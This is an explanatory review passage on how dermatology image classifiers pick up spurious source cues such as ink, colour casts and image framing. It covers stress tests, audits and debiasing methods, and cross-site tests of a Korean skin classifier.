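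Ink and rulers are visible, so a clinic can keep them out of the frame. *Stress testing reveals gaps in clinic readiness of image-based diagnostic artificial intelligence models* (Young, Fernandez and colleagues, 2021) examines changes that a doctor would barely notice.

They trained networks to tell melanomas from nevi, using pictures from a veterans' hospital in San Francisco, the ISIC archive and two other collections. By the usual measures, these networks did about as well as dermatologists. One of the seven test sets consisted of 101 lesions from consecutive referrals to the same hospital's teledermatology service. Fourteen dermatologists also judged these lesions, and the team matched the network's sensitivity to theirs by having it flag any lesion to which it gave a melanoma probability above 20.9%.

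For 79 of the lesions, the hospital had more than one photograph from the same visit. The main network flagged 24 of these lesions (30%) in one photograph and cleared them in another.

Some of these changes in prediction may be legitimate, because the pictures differ in angle or distance and one view may show a feature that another misses. A dermatologist's judgment might also depend on which picture she saw, but the study didn't measure how often that happens.

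The second test doesn't have this problem. The team rotated each picture, flipped it left to right, or adjusted its brightness or contrast, none of which changes the lesion itself. Yet 16 of the 101 lesions (15.8%) got different answers for different versions of the same photograph. Across all the test sets, the share ranged from 6.5% to 22%.

The changes in score were mostly small, with a median change in melanoma probability of 0.014 across the three test sets that dermatologists had also judged. A lesion at 20% needs a change of only 0.01 to cross a threshold of 20.9%, while a lesion at 2% or 90% needs a much larger one. The unstable answers must therefore come mainly from lesions near the threshold, where a doctor is most likely to want help, plus a few lesions whose scores changed a lot.

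A lesion counted as unstable if any of its versions got a different answer, so the share of unstable lesions grows with the number of versions. If each version had an independent 5% chance of getting a different answer, about 40% of lesions would be unstable after ten versions. The 15.8% is therefore neither an error rate nor the chance that turning the camera changes the diagnosis, but the measure is useful for comparing two classifiers on the same set of changes.

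The instability is still surprising, because Young and colleagues had trained the networks with the same kinds of rotation and brightness change so that these would not affect the outputs. They suggest that training covers only some of the infinitely many ways to alter a picture. Averaging the outputs over several altered copies of each picture did not improve the AUC.

### Confidence on new pictures

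The same study checked calibration, which is how closely a classifier's confidence matches its accuracy. If a well-calibrated classifier gives 100 answers with 90% confidence, about 90 of them are right. A classifier can have a high AUC and still be badly calibrated.

Young and colleagues adjusted each network's confidence using images held back from its own training sources. On the teledermatology pictures, the main network's adjusted confidence implied 90.7% accuracy, but its actual accuracy was 77.2%, which means it made about two and a half times as many errors as expected. It was overconfident on every test set, and more so on ordinary clinical pictures than on hand-curated collections. The team also trained networks that could decline to answer, but these were no better at identifying when to do so.

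This comparison is weaker evidence about photography than the rotations are, because the teledermatology lesions weren't the ones used for the adjustment. Harder cases could account for some or all of the 13 points. Either way, a doctor who relied on the confidence figure in the new setting would trust the network too much.

### Pictures without the lesion

Another way to look for source cues is to remove the lesion and test whether a network can still predict the diagnosis. Bissoto, Fornaciali and colleagues (2019) did this in *(De)Constructing Bias on Skin Lesion Datasets*, using images from ISIC and the *Interactive Atlas of Dermoscopy*. They first blacked out the lesion, then covered it with a black rectangle to hide its outline, and finally enlarged the rectangle to at least 70% of the picture to hide the lesion's size. Networks trained on these pictures still did better than chance.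 The team noted that the networks even beat a published benchmark of dermatologists' performance, although the dermatologists had judged a different set of pictures.

The border of a picture contains information about the diagnosis. Some of it probably comes from rulers, ink and differences between cameras. Some may be medically relevant, because the surrounding skin shows sun damage and gives hints about the patient's age and the part of the body. A network given only the border has to use this information, but a network trained on whole pictures may not rely on it, because it can also use the lesion.

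A more recent study appears to find the same thing in an extreme form. In *Unmasking Biases and Reliability Concerns in Convolutional Neural Networks Analysis of Cancer Pathology Images*, Okonoda, Martinez and colleagues (2026) cut 20-by-20-pixel patches from the corners and centre of each picture and trained four standard networks on them. One of their collections was DermaMNIST, a version of HAM10000 with much smaller pictures. Every network was 93.42% accurate on its corner patches, compared with about 94% to 95% on whole pictures. They conclude that the networks can identify cancer from patches with no medical content.

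We think this is mistaken, at least for the skin images. Four different networks, each tested on four different corners, are unlikely to get the same score to two decimal places unless they all give the same answer to every picture. DermaMNIST's test set has 2,005 images, so a score of 93.42% means 1,873 correct answers. A program that always answered "no cancer" would get exactly this score if 132 of the images counted as cancer.

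The figures from the older ISIC challenges fit this explanation too:

| Test set | Accuracy on patches (VGG16 network) | Accuracy of always answering "no melanoma" |
|---|---|---|
| ISIC 2016 | 80.21% | 304 of 379, or 80.21% |
| ISIC 2017 | about 80.5% | 483 of 600, or 80.5% |

Okonoda and colleagues compare their results with 50%, which they call chance, but that comparison is right only if half of the test images show cancer.

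The DermaMNIST figure suggests that the team may also have mixed up the category numbers and counted melanomas as benign. The study lists melanoma and basal cell carcinoma as the cancers in this collection. Together they make up 1,627 of the 10,015 images in HAM10000, so always answering "no cancer" should be right in only about 84% of cases. But the smaller class in the study had 458 training images, which matches the combined total for basal cell carcinoma and vascular lesions, which are benign. HAM10000 has 514 images of the first and 142 of the second, and DermaMNIST uses 70% of the images for training, which would be about 459 of those 656.

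The paper does report a second run on DermaMNIST, with 458 images in each class, in which accuracy on the patches was often above 90%. But the test images probably weren't balanced, so always guessing the more common class could have scored well above the 50% it would score on a balanced test. In the matching run on the ISIC 2018 images, the networks were about 63% accurate on corner patches but detected only 2.5% to 8.2% of the cancers. If half the test lesions had been cancers, a network that missed so many could have been at most 54% accurate. The test set must therefore have been mostly benign, and always answering "benign" would have scored at least 61.8%. If the DermaMNIST test set was unbalanced in the same way, an accuracy a little above 90% could be worse than always answering "benign".

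After balancing the classes in the ISIC 2019 images, Okonoda and colleagues found that patches predicted the diagnosis about as well as chance. Their results therefore give little reason to think that the corners of skin images reveal the diagnosis. The 2019 experiment is better evidence because it used AUC, which a model cannot raise by always choosing the most common class.

### Duplicate pictures

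Even a network that really beats chance on lesion-free pictures may not be using source cues. If the training and test sets contain different photographs of the same lesion, the network could recognise the surrounding skin or lighting and repeat the diagnosis it learned.

Abhishek, Jain and Hamarneh (2024), in *Investigating the Quality of DermaMNIST and Fitzpatrick17k Dermatological Image Datasets*, found that DermaMNIST's 10,015 images show only 7,470 lesions. The makers of DermaMNIST split it by image, so 641 lesions have pictures in both the training and test sets. Abhishek and colleagues also used software to search for near-identical pictures and found 18 pairs that show the same lesion, though HAM10000 lists them as different lesions.

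Scores unexpectedly rose when Abhishek and colleagues removed this overlap by moving all pictures of the affected lesions into the training set. A standard network's accuracy went from 73.5% to 82.5%, and its AUC from 0.917 to 0.946. This doesn't mean that duplicates are harmless, because the correction also gave the network more training images and removed from the test set every lesion that had a second picture in the training set. Doctors may well photograph difficult lesions more often, in which case the remaining test lesions would be easier.

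The same team tested on 1,511 images from the 2018 ISIC challenge, and accuracy was only 67.6%. These images don't overlap with the training images, but they also show different lesions, some from other clinics. Neither comparison isolates the effect of duplicates. The best estimate of that effect for HAM10000 is still the loss of about two points of accuracy in the NeuroPlast experiment.

Duplicate images could explain part of the 2019 result with lesion-free pictures, since Abhishek and colleagues describe repeated images in several ISIC collections. Repeating the test with the data split by patient would check this. Duplicates can't explain the Heidelberg results, where only the picture given to an already trained network changed.

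### Ink and multimodal models

*Visual concept ranking uncovers medical shortcuts used by large multimodal models* (Janizek, Xu and colleagues, 2026) found the same problem with ink in at least one large multimodal model. These models take both pictures and text and reply in words. They learn from much broader collections of material than the networks discussed so far, which were trained specifically to classify images, so they might be expected to depend less on the habits of a few skin clinics.

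Researchers asked OpenFlamingo-3B-Instruct, a small model whose inner workings are open to study, whether skin lesions were benign or malignant. They searched thousands of possible visual concepts and found that "tattoo" and "purpura/petechiae" (bleeding under the skin) raised the probability the model gave to "malignant". The pictures that best matched these concepts showed blue and purple markings like those dermatologists draw on the skin before a biopsy.

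They then used another AI model to generate pictures of plain skin, added blue and purple dots, and compared the tested model's output on each picture with and without the dots. When the prompt contained only the question, the dots raised the probability of "malignant" on both lighter and darker skin. When the prompt also included example pictures with their diagnoses, the dots raised it only on darker skin.

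Unlike the Heidelberg network, which had one fixed response to ink, this model responded differently depending on the prompt and the patient's skin tone. A hospital that tests such a model with one prompt therefore can't assume the result holds for another. Janizek and colleagues suggest the example pictures may differ in how often ink appears on each skin tone, but they didn't test this.

Using generated pictures isolates the effect of the dots, but the experiment doesn't measure sensitivity or specificity for real lesions. The search needs access to a model's internal calculations, so the team couldn't apply it to commercial models, the best of which are much stronger than OpenFlamingo. The second half of the experiment doesn't need that access, so anyone can add dots to a picture of a mole and ask a commercial model about both versions.

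## Finding source cues inside trained classifiers, and trying to remove them

Adding ink or a ruler to a picture tests only a cue that someone already suspects. To find unsuspected cues, researchers can change a picture until the classifier's answer changes, then look at what is different. DeGrave and colleagues did this with five classifiers. Their preprint came out in 2023, and *Nature Biomedical Engineering* later published the study, according to *More than skin deep* (2024), a news item from the University of Washington's Allen School.

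### The five classifiers and their scores

DeepDerm is a reconstruction of a well-known 2017 program, built with the original training data. ModelDerm 2018 is an academic program, and a later version has approval for use in Europe. Scanoma and Smart Skin Cancer Detection are phone apps for the general public whose developers haven't published their training data. The fifth program is a reduced copy of the winner of a 2020 ISIC competition. The winner combined 90 networks and needed 720 calculations for each picture, so the team trained only three networks using the same method. The copy had an AUC of 0.966 in internal tests, against 0.985 for the original.

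The team tested how well each program distinguished melanomas from benign lesions that resemble them. They used 20,260 dermoscopic images from the ISIC 2019 collection; 889 clinical images from Fitzpatrick17k, which was gathered from online atlases; and 282 clinical images from DDI, a set of biopsied lesions from Stanford's clinics. DDI is the only one of the three that was certainly not used to train any of the programs.

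The preprint charts the AUCs without giving the numbers, but parts of the ranking are clear. None of the five programs did satisfactorily on DDI. ModelDerm, which had trained only on clinical images, did worst on dermoscopic ones, though some of the other programs had an unfair advantage there because they had trained on ISIC images. The competition copy had never trained on a clinical image, yet it did best on clinical images once the team allowed for overlap with the training data. Training on the matching image type was therefore a poor predictor of which program would do well.

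The low scores on DDI have several possible causes, including rare diseases, a wider range of skin tones and the difficulty of lesions that needed a biopsy. The scores alone can't be used to distinguish these causes from a reliance on source cues.

### Altering a picture until the answer changes

For each classifier, DeGrave and colleagues trained two programs, called generators, to redraw pictures. They trained one on the ISIC images and the other on Fitzpatrick17k, making ten generators in all. A generator takes a picture and a target score, such as a melanoma probability between 0.8 and 0.9, and produces a new version of the picture.

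Training pushes the generator towards three goals. The classifier must give the new picture a score close to the target. A third network, which learns to tell real photographs from generated ones, must classify the new picture as real. And if the generator receives its own output with the original score as the target, it must return something close to the original picture, which keeps the lesion recognisable and discourages needless changes. The result is a pair of pictures of the same lesion, one that the classifier classes as benign and one that it classes as malignant.

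A generator could still mislead investigators by changing a feature that often accompanies melanoma but that the classifier ignores. To test for this, the team used a classifier trained on images without dots and added a red dot to the corner of every melanoma picture used to train the generator. With an earlier version of the method, the generator changed both the lesion and the dot, which would have led an investigator to think the classifier relied on a cue it had probably never learned. The team's revised version left the dot unchanged.

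Two dermatologists then compared the pictures in each pair. The pairs came from 100 dermoscopic and 92 clinical originals, chosen because the generators had produced usable pairs from them for all five classifiers. The dermatologists did not know which classifier a pair came from or which picture it had classified as malignant, which matters because both were authors of the study. They first decided which picture looked more like a melanoma, then noted every difference they could see. For the first 100 pairs they used their own words, which the team turned into a list that they could choose from or add to afterwards.

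The table lists some of the differences they found.

| Difference between the pictures | Effect on the classifiers | Medical meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Darker lesion | More malignant, except for ModelDerm on dermoscopic images | Dermatologists use it |
| More colours in the lesion | Usually more malignant | Dermatologists use it |
| Irregular pigment network | More malignant for DeepDerm and both apps, on dermoscopic images | Dermatologists use it |
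| Brown spots on the surrounding skin | Depends on the classifier | May reflect age or sun exposure |
| Hair | Usually more benign on dermoscopic images, sometimes more malignant on clinical ones | May indicate the part of the body |
| Deeper skin grooves | More benign for Scanoma and ModelDerm | May indicate age or the part of the body |
| Darker surrounding skin | More malignant, on clinical images | Could be skin tone, shadow or exposure |
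| Pinker picture | More benign for DeepDerm, more malignant for Scanoma | Probably lighting or camera settings |

A darker lesion was the most common difference for every classifier, which is reassuring. Differences in the surrounding skin are harder to judge. Sun damage is a risk factor for melanoma, so a classifier that responds to brown spots may be picking up something medically useful, although no established guideline for diagnosing melanoma uses them. In an article from Stanford's AI institute (HAI), Roxana Daneshjou, one of the two dermatologists, called the link with hair an incorrect association. The preprint's wording is more cautious, since hair can suggest where on the body a lesion is.

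The pink tint is the clearest source cue. It usually covered the whole picture, as a change in lighting or the camera's colour balance would. The dermatologists noted it in up to 42% of the pairs for the competition copy.

To test this cue directly, the team shifted the colours of all 20,260 ISIC images by a visible but plausible amount and ran each classifier on the originals and the shifted copies. Pinker pictures lowered DeepDerm's scores and raised Scanoma's, as the altered pairs had suggested. The largest average change in any classifier was a 0.17 drop in DeepDerm's score. If their thresholds stayed fixed, DeepDerm would therefore tend to miss more melanomas in a clinic with pinker pictures, and Scanoma would tend to raise more false alarms. The test measured only scores, so the number of extra misses or false alarms can't be estimated from it.

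The audit has other limits. The dermatologists could report only differences they could see and describe, and how often they noticed a difference doesn't measure its effect, because a subtle change may move the score a lot. Features that are rare in the original pictures, such as plasters, would seldom appear in the altered ones. The generator can also fail to separate causes, so the audit can't establish whether darker surrounding skin raised the scores because of skin tone or lighting. Either would be a problem for patients with dark skin, since cameras often reproduce dark skin less accurately.

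The team did not make altered pictures from DDI, because 282 images are too few to train a generator. The audit shows that the five classifiers respond to conditions that vary between clinics, but not how much of their poor performance at Stanford this explains.

A classifier is not necessarily trustworthy because it appears to work as a doctor does. Scanoma agreed with the dermatologists more often than any other program about which picture in a pair looked malignant, but other programs were better at recognising melanoma.

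### Why heat maps miss a colour tint

Researchers usually look for source cues with a heat map (or saliency map), which colours each part of a picture according to how much it contributed to the score. This works for a ruler, which is in one place, but not for a tint that covers the whole picture.

A heat map, which shows how much each pixel contributes to a network's score, can fail to expose a color cast from a lamp. Suppose the score rises with the average redness of the picture. Every pixel counts equally, so the map is uniform and doesn't reveal the cue. If the network gives more weight to redness in the lesion, the map highlights the lesion. An investigator would take that as a good sign, even though the redness came from the lamp.

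DeGrave and colleagues used three methods to make heat maps for the copy of the competition classifier. They learned only that the classifier might be using the lesion, and the three methods did not always agree even on that. A heat map also can't show whether a classifier is responding to how dark a lesion is or how many colours it has, because both features are in the same place.

Heat maps can be unstable too. In *CAMEO*, researchers added invisible noise to 3,000 pictures from HAM10000 and recomputed the maps. About a quarter of the maps changed so much that the researchers classed them as unstable.

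### Auditing the images before training

Another approach is to check the training images for cues before training a classifier. In *Detecting Dataset Bias in Medical AI*, Drenkow, Pavlak and colleagues (2025) measure each recorded attribute's utility, which is how strongly it is associated with the diagnosis, and its detectability, which is how well a program can infer it from the image. A source cue needs both. For example, a classifier couldn't use the clinic as a cue if most cancers came from one clinic but its images looked like the others', and it would gain nothing from recognizing the clinic if every clinic's patients had the same mix of diseases.

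They applied this to the 25,331 ISIC 2019 training images, grouped into malignant and benign.

| Attribute | Utility | Detectability |
|---|---|---|
| Year | 0.052 | 0.862 |
| Image height | 0.050 | 0.887 |
| Image width | 0.048 | 0.865 |
| Patient's age | 0.035 | 0.112 |
| Part of the body | 0.012 | 0.169 |
| Sex | 0.003 | 0.168 |
| Skin colour | 0.000 | 0.424 |

The year and the dimensions of the image rank highest, though neither describes the skin. Drenkow and colleagues interpret them as stand-ins for the camera or the clinic. That fits the 2019 collection, whose sources differ greatly in their share of melanomas. Resizing pictures to a common format does not hide their source. The team had resized and cropped every picture to the same dimensions before the audit, so the program must have inferred the original height from something else in the image, perhaps its sharpness or framing.

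A tester can check whether image height and width predict the diagnosis. This is useful when nobody recorded which clinic the images came from, because most files still have these dimensions.

To estimate the possible damage, the team gave networks a fully detectable artificial cue and varied its utility. At the levels they found in the ISIC images, a network that relied on such a cue could lose about 0.2 of AUC when the cue stopped working. This is a rough worst case, and a real classifier may lose less. The audit excluded images with any missing attribute, so it may describe only part of the collection. The two measures also can't distinguish a source cue from a legitimate one. Age, for example, is associated with cancer for medical reasons, and only someone who knows the field can decide whether a classifier may use it.

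### Planting a cue of known strength

An audit of the images shows which cues a classifier could learn, but not which ones it learned. To find out, researchers often train a simple program, called a linear probe, to infer from the numbers computed in a trained network's intermediate layers whether a picture contains, say, a ruler. If the probe succeeds, they may conclude that the network relies on rulers.

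That conclusion can be wrong. Suppose most of the melanoma pictures in the audit contain a ruler and few of the others do. A network that recognises melanoma from the lesion alone will produce different numbers for melanomas than for other lesions, and the probe can use those numbers to guess which pictures contain a ruler.

In *ICON decomposition*, Rane, Simnacher and colleagues (2026) try to avoid this by considering all the candidate cues together with the diagnosis. Their method measures how much a layer's numbers vary from picture to picture and divides that variation among the diagnosis, each cue, and a remainder that none of them explains. When a cue and the diagnosis could both explain the same variation, the method assigns it to the stronger of the two. It should therefore assign almost no variation to a ruler that merely appears alongside melanoma.

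They tested the method on networks whose reliance on a cue they could control. They trained ten networks on ISIC 2019 after inserting the image of a microscope lens into a share of the melanoma pictures, which ranged from 0% to 90% across the networks. As the share increased, the importance that ICON assigned to the lens in the network's final output rose from about 0% to 43%. These importance scores are percentages of a total that covers nine diagnoses and nine artefacts, so 43% does not mean that the lens determined the output in 43% of cases.

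For the more demanding test, Rane and colleagues audited the network that had never seen the lens in training. They used sets of pictures in which the correlation between the lens and melanoma increased up to 0.94. ICON assigned the lens less than 1% in the last two layers for every set. The linear probe's figure rose with the correlation and reached 12%, although the network could not have learned the cue.

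This network didn't need the lens as a cue. Its early layers detected the lens, which was plainly visible in the pictures, but its later layers filtered it out. In a network trained with the lens in 40% of melanoma pictures, the lens remained prominent all the way to the output. Evidence that a network detects a ruler is therefore weak evidence that the ruler affects its diagnosis.

ICON needs access to a network's internal calculations, which most companies don't provide, and someone must first label the pictures for each cue. A lens, which is either present or absent, is also an easier target than a colour cast. If nobody listed the colour cast as a cue, its effect should end up in the unexplained remainder along with any unlisted signs of real disease, so a large remainder could come from either.

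### Cutting out the background

The simplest remedy is to remove everything but the lesion from the picture. In the Heidelberg pen-mark study, the network did best on pictures cropped close to the lesion. But the cropped pictures showed the same lesions from the same hospital, so the result is weak evidence of how the network would perform in another clinic.

A more thorough version is segmentation, in which a program traces the outline of the lesion and blanks out the rest. The outline has to be accurate, and the results in *CAMEO* are discouraging. Researchers score an outline by dividing the area that both the program and the dermatologist marked by the area that either marked, so 1 is a perfect match. On 2,332 pictures from HAM10000, a standard method that takes the darkest region as the lesion averaged 0.55 and scored below 0.1 on 6.8% of the pictures. A neural network built for the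 task scores about 0.79 when given a box around the lesion, but only about 0.16 without one.

The errors are also probably systematic. A method that looks for the darkest region will make mistakes on unpigmented lesions and on pictures with dark corners. Dark corners vary with the dermatoscope, so the mistakes could themselves become a source cue.

Masking out the skin around a lesion, even with a perfect outline, doesn't change the lesion's tint, blur or exposure. It also doesn't change the lesion's size in the frame, which depends partly on how close the camera was. Sun damage in the surrounding skin may help with the diagnosis, and masking removes it.

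### Training a network to ignore the source

Developers can also try to make the network "unlearn" the source instead of editing the picture. While the main network learns to diagnose, a second network is trained to predict the camera or clinic from the main network's internal numbers. Developers adjust the main network so that its diagnoses improve and the second network's predictions get worse. If this works, the internal numbers still contain information about the disease but can no longer be used to identify the camera or clinic.

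Source cues are hard to remove when the source and the disease are correlated. In the invented example from the start, 10% of clinic A's pictures and 90% of clinic B's are malignant, so anyone who knows the correct diagnosis can guess the clinic correctly nine times out of ten. To hide the clinic completely, the classifier would have to flag the same share of pictures from each. If it has sensitivity s and wrongly flags a share f of benign lesions at both clinics, it flags 0.1s + 0.9f of the pictures from A and 0.9s + 0.1f of those from B. These are equal only if s = f, when the classifier flags benign lesions as often as cancers and is useless.

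Developers can avoid this problem by having the second network compare only pictures with the same diagnosis. To do this, they need to know the source of every training image and have enough cases of each diagnosis from each source. A source such as the MoleMax has too few melanomas.

*CAMEO* includes one test of this kind of training, in which a network was trained to ignore the brightness of the skin at the edge of the picture. The researchers tested this network and ordinary ones on 342 pictures from HAM10000, half of them melanomas, and again after pasting the same lesions onto artificial skin of another tone. The specially trained network's accuracy fell from 83.3% on the original pictures to 73.4% on the pasted ones. Ordinary networks averaged 74.5% on the pasted ones, so the training seems not to have helped. This was a single training run by researchers who were proposing a different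 remedy, and it concerned brightness rather than the camera.

### Repainting the surrounding skin

*CAMEO* proposes keeping the background but making it uninformative. The researchers computed heat maps for a first classifier and used them to outline the lesion in each training picture. They repainted everything outside the outline with artificial skin in one of six tones, from very light to dark brown. They then trained a new classifier on the original and repainted pictures together. Since a melanoma could now appear on any skin tone, the tone no longer helped predict it.

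This worked on repainted test pictures. When the researchers placed each of 150 lesions on six backgrounds, the ordinary network's answer changed in 19.8% of cases and the new network's in 5.4%. Over five training runs, repainting lowered the ordinary network's accuracy by an average of 8.2 percentage points and the new network's by 2.1.

Some of that gain may come from how the researchers made the test. They repainted the test pictures by the same procedure as the training pictures, so only the new network had practice with pasted lesions. The outlines were also poor, with an average match of 0.42, and some probably cut off part of the lesion. If an answer changed after such a cut, skin tone might not have been the cause.

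Training with realistic skin tones as backgrounds worked no better than training with random backgrounds. On the pasted pictures, the network trained with random backgrounds was 81.6% accurate, compared with 81.0% for the one trained with skin tones. A network trained with a flat colour was only 56.4% accurate, probably because a uniform background is itself an easy cue to learn.

The researchers also tested the networks on 100 real pictures of lesions on dark skin, half of them melanomas, from parts of the ISIC archive outside HAM10000. The table shows the results, and its last column is calculated from the other two.

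| Network | All 100 pictures | The 63 most like the training images | The other 37 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, 1,548 training images | 64% | 81.0% | about 35% |
| Same images plus repainted copies | 66% | 79.4% | about 43% |
| Ordinary, all 6,998 training images | 82% | 85.7% | about 76% |

With repainting, the classifier got two more pictures right out of 100, which could easily be chance. On the 63 familiar pictures, the AUC was lower with repainting (0.676) than without it (0.796), but that sample is also small.

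The researchers argue that the other 37 pictures are too unlike the training images to be a fair test of the network. But the network trained on all the images classified about three quarters of those 37 correctly, so it was possible to classify most of them. A clinic would also have to decide what to do for those patients, and the ordinary network trained on fewer images misclassified more than half of the 37 pictures.

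The first two networks had fewer training images because the researchers discarded 5,450 pictures of non-melanoma lesions to make the melanoma and non-melanoma groups the same size. Restoring those pictures, without any repainting, raised accuracy on the external test by 18 points but lowered it on the HAM10000 test from 84.8% to 74.3%. The extra pictures came from the same clinics as the rest, so they added no new source. They may have exposed the network to a wider variety of non-melanoma lesions. They may also have made it less likely to classify a lesion as melanoma, which would help if dark skin was causing false alarms. In one of the paper's examples, darkening only the background raised the ordinary network's melanoma probability from 0.46 to 0.90 for a non-melanoma lesion.

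## One Korean classifier tested abroad and on the internet

When one classifier does well in Vienna and a different one does badly in Denmark, the difference could as easily be due to the programs as to the places. Testing the same program in several settings avoids this problem. Model Dermatology, a program for clinical images built by a group of Korean dermatologists and engineers, has a longer record of such tests than most. Its developers opened it to the public, which Fujisawa and colleagues thought noteworthy because outsiders could then check it. The 2018 version is one of the five classifiers that DeGrave's team audited, and it did poorly on the DDI images from Stanford.

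### From Korea to Edinburgh

*Classification of the Clinical Images for Benign and Malignant Cutaneous Tumors*, by Han, Kim and colleagues, describes the first version of the classifier, which sorted skin growths into 12 benign and malignant types. It was trained on 19,398 photographs from Asan Medical Center in Seoul, online atlases, and a public collection called MED-NODE. On test images from Asan, its AUC was 0.96 for both melanoma and basal cell carcinoma but 0.83 for squamous cell carcinoma.

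The team also tested the classifier on photographs from an image library in Edinburgh, where the patients had paler skin. *A systematic review and meta-analysis of artificial intelligence versus clinicians* reports an AUC for telling malignant from benign growths of 0.91 on 260 Korean images and 0.89 on 220 from Edinburgh. Sensitivity fell from 86.4% to 85.1% and specificity from 85.5% to 81.3%, a small increase of about four false alarms for every 100 benign lesions. Sixteen dermatologists did about as well as the classifier.

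### The test on 100 American cancers

Navarrete-Dechent, Dusza and colleagues reported a much worse result the same year in *Automated Dermatological Diagnosis* (2018). They gave the program clinical images of 100 skin cancers from the ISIC archive. The cancers were 40 basal cell carcinomas, 37 melanomas and 23 squamous cell carcinomas, all from consecutive biopsied cases in white patients in the southern United States. The program's first choice was correct for 29 of them. With only 100 images, the true rate could plausibly be between 21% and 39%.

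This 29% can't be compared directly with the 85.1% sensitivity in Edinburgh, because the two figures measure different things. To count as correct in the American test, the program had to name the exact cancer out of 12 diagnoses. Labelling a squamous cell carcinoma as basal cell carcinoma counted as an error, though a patient who followed that answer would still have gone to a doctor. The share of cancers the program would have flagged as malignant must be at least 29%, and may be much higher.

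Navarrete-Dechent and colleagues also found that zooming in or out, rotating a picture, or adjusting its brightness and contrast could change the program's answer. In the images the developers had used to compare the program with dermatologists, they found ink on 28% of the malignant images and 19.3% of the benign ones. Ink could therefore have helped the program in that comparison, but not by much. A program that recognised only ink would have had an AUC of about 0.54 on those images, compared with the 0.91 and 0.89 that the real one achieved.

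The developers' letter, *Interpretation of the Outputs of a Deep Learning Model* (Han, Lim and colleagues, 2018), appeared in the same issue of the journal. Narla and colleagues discuss both letters in the commentary that contains their remark about rulers, and treat them as a guide to the opportunities and pitfalls of automated diagnosis.

Four features of the test affect how much the American result counts against the program, and one is the type of image. The program was trained on ordinary photographs. The 100 test images were also clinical photographs, not the dermoscopic images ISIC is best known for, so the test was fair in this respect.

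The framing of the pictures is a better explanation for the score. Zooming changed the program's answers, so a different crop might have produced a higher score. But this helps the program's reputation more than its users, because someone who uploads a photograph of a mole doesn't know which crop will give the right answer. If two crops give different answers, at least one of them is wrong.

The objection about thresholds is sound, and it involves more than the difference between naming a specific cancer and flagging a lesion as suspicious. Every lesion in the test was a cancer, so the test could not measure specificity or AUC for comparison with the Edinburgh figures.

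Differences between the patients may well have contributed to the lower score. Most of the hospital photographs used in training were Korean, and skin cancers can look different on paler skin. Basal cell carcinoma, for instance, more often contains brown pigment in East Asian patients. But pale skin can hardly be the whole explanation, because the patients in the Edinburgh library had pale skin too. Heavier sun damage in the southern United States might have made a difference, but the test can't separate its effect from those of the camera and the choice of cases.

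The American test shows that the program often failed to name common cancers and gave unstable answers, but it is poor evidence of how much performance fell between countries.

### Biopsied lesions in Seoul

Performance can drop without a change of country. Han, Moon and colleagues (2020) tested a later version of the classifier at Severance Hospital in Seoul, using 40,331 photographs of 10,426 biopsied lesions, of which 1,222 were malignant. According to the study's preprint, the AUC was 0.863, lower than the first version's 0.89 in Edinburgh. The choice of cases probably explains much of the difference, since every benign lesion had looked suspicious enough to biopsy.

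This test also compared the program's diagnoses with those that 65 doctors wrote down when they requested the biopsies, a comparison most tests lack. The program had a sensitivity of 79.1% and a specificity of 76.9%, while the doctors had 88.1% and 83.8%, counting their top three diagnoses. The doctors had examined the patients, but the program had only photographs. Han and colleagues report that the program did nearly as well as other dermatologists who worked from photographs alone. A test limited to photographs would therefore have missed the advantage doctors get from examining the patient.

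The program might still help a doctor who uses it alongside an examination. ecancer's *new artificial intelligence system can empower medical professionals in diagnosing skin diseases* describes an experiment with what appears to be the version for 134 disorders. The program did about as well as dermatology residents and slightly worse than dermatologists. When 47 clinicians answered on their own and then revised their answers after seeing the program's, their sensitivity for malignancy rose from 77.4% to 86.8%. Part of that gain could come from taking a second look, and sensitivity can also rise because people become more willing to suspect cancer.

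### The 2021 version in four settings

By 2021 the program covered 184 disorders. The developers had focused on improving the training data rather than the network's design. They added many cropped pictures of lesions and of skin without lesions, and searched the web for images of common conditions, such as contact dermatitis, and of patients of more varied ethnicity. They accepted that some labels would be wrong. In earlier work on nail fungus, they had got better results with 49,567 roughly labelled images than with 3,741 accurately labelled ones.

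In *The degradation of performance of a state-of-the-art skin image classifier*, Han, Navarrete-Dechent and colleagues (2022) then tested this version on four sets of images. Three of the program's critics from 2018, including Navarrete-Dechent, co-wrote the paper. The developers also took part, so the study isn't independent, but it has a great advantage over the earlier tests because the program was the same in all four settings. Changes to its design or training therefore can't explain the differences in its scores.

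Doctors at three university hospitals took the Korean images, and professional photographers took the Edinburgh ones. In Chile, patients photographed their own skin for teledermatology appointments. *Human-AI interaction in skin cancer diagnosis* reports that this set contained 340 lesions from 281 consecutive patients.

The fourth set came from a melanoma forum on Reddit, where people post pictures of spots that worry them. The team downloaded 1,356 consecutive images posted between January 2020 and July 2021. They removed 50 unsuitable ones, such as dermoscopic images and pictures taken after surgery, and another 24 that the experts could not diagnose, mostly because of blur. That left 1,282 images of 1,201 cases.

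In the table, "first choice" is the share of images for which the program's top diagnosis was correct, and "top three" is the share for which one of its top three diagnoses was correct.

| Images | Number | Malignant | How the team fixed the diagnosis | First choice | Top three | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Korean hospitals | 2,101 | 8.7% | Biopsy for cancers, otherwise biopsy or a doctor's opinion | 54.5% | 77.6% | 0.969 |
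| Edinburgh | 1,300 | 37.0% | Biopsy for cancers | 64.0% | 84.1% | 0.925 |
| Chile | 340 | 1.2% | Mostly a doctor's opinion | 46.5% | 66.8% | Too few cancers |
| Reddit | 1,282 | 9.6% | Vote by five specialists | 39.2% | 67.2% | 0.800 |

(The paper also gives the number of Korean images as 2,201, but its results for malignancy fit the smaller number.)

The program named the correct disease more often on the Edinburgh images than on the Korean ones, but its AUC was lower on the Edinburgh images. Naming the disease was easier in the Edinburgh set because it contains only 10 diseases, compared with 133 in the Korean set. Telling cancer from benign conditions was harder because every benign Edinburgh image shows a growth of some kind. About two thirds of the non-malignant Korean images show conditions other than growths, such as acne, eczema or infections, which are easier to tell from cancer.

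As a rough calculation, suppose the program ranked every Korean cancer above every one of those other conditions. For the overall AUC to be 0.969, its AUC for cancers against benign growths alone would have to be about 0.90, which is lower than the 0.925 in Edinburgh. The real Korean figure is probably somewhat higher, since the program almost certainly wasn't perfect on the other conditions. Still, the apparent loss of 0.044 between Korea and Scotland may not reflect any loss of skill.

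### The same threshold in different places

The team used the Korean images to choose two thresholds, one that flagged 90% of the cancers and one that flagged 80%. They then applied both to images from elsewhere without adjustment.

| Images | Lower threshold: sensitivity | Lower threshold: specificity | Higher threshold: sensitivity | Higher threshold: specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Korean hospitals | 90.1% | 91.7% | 80.8% | 95.9% |
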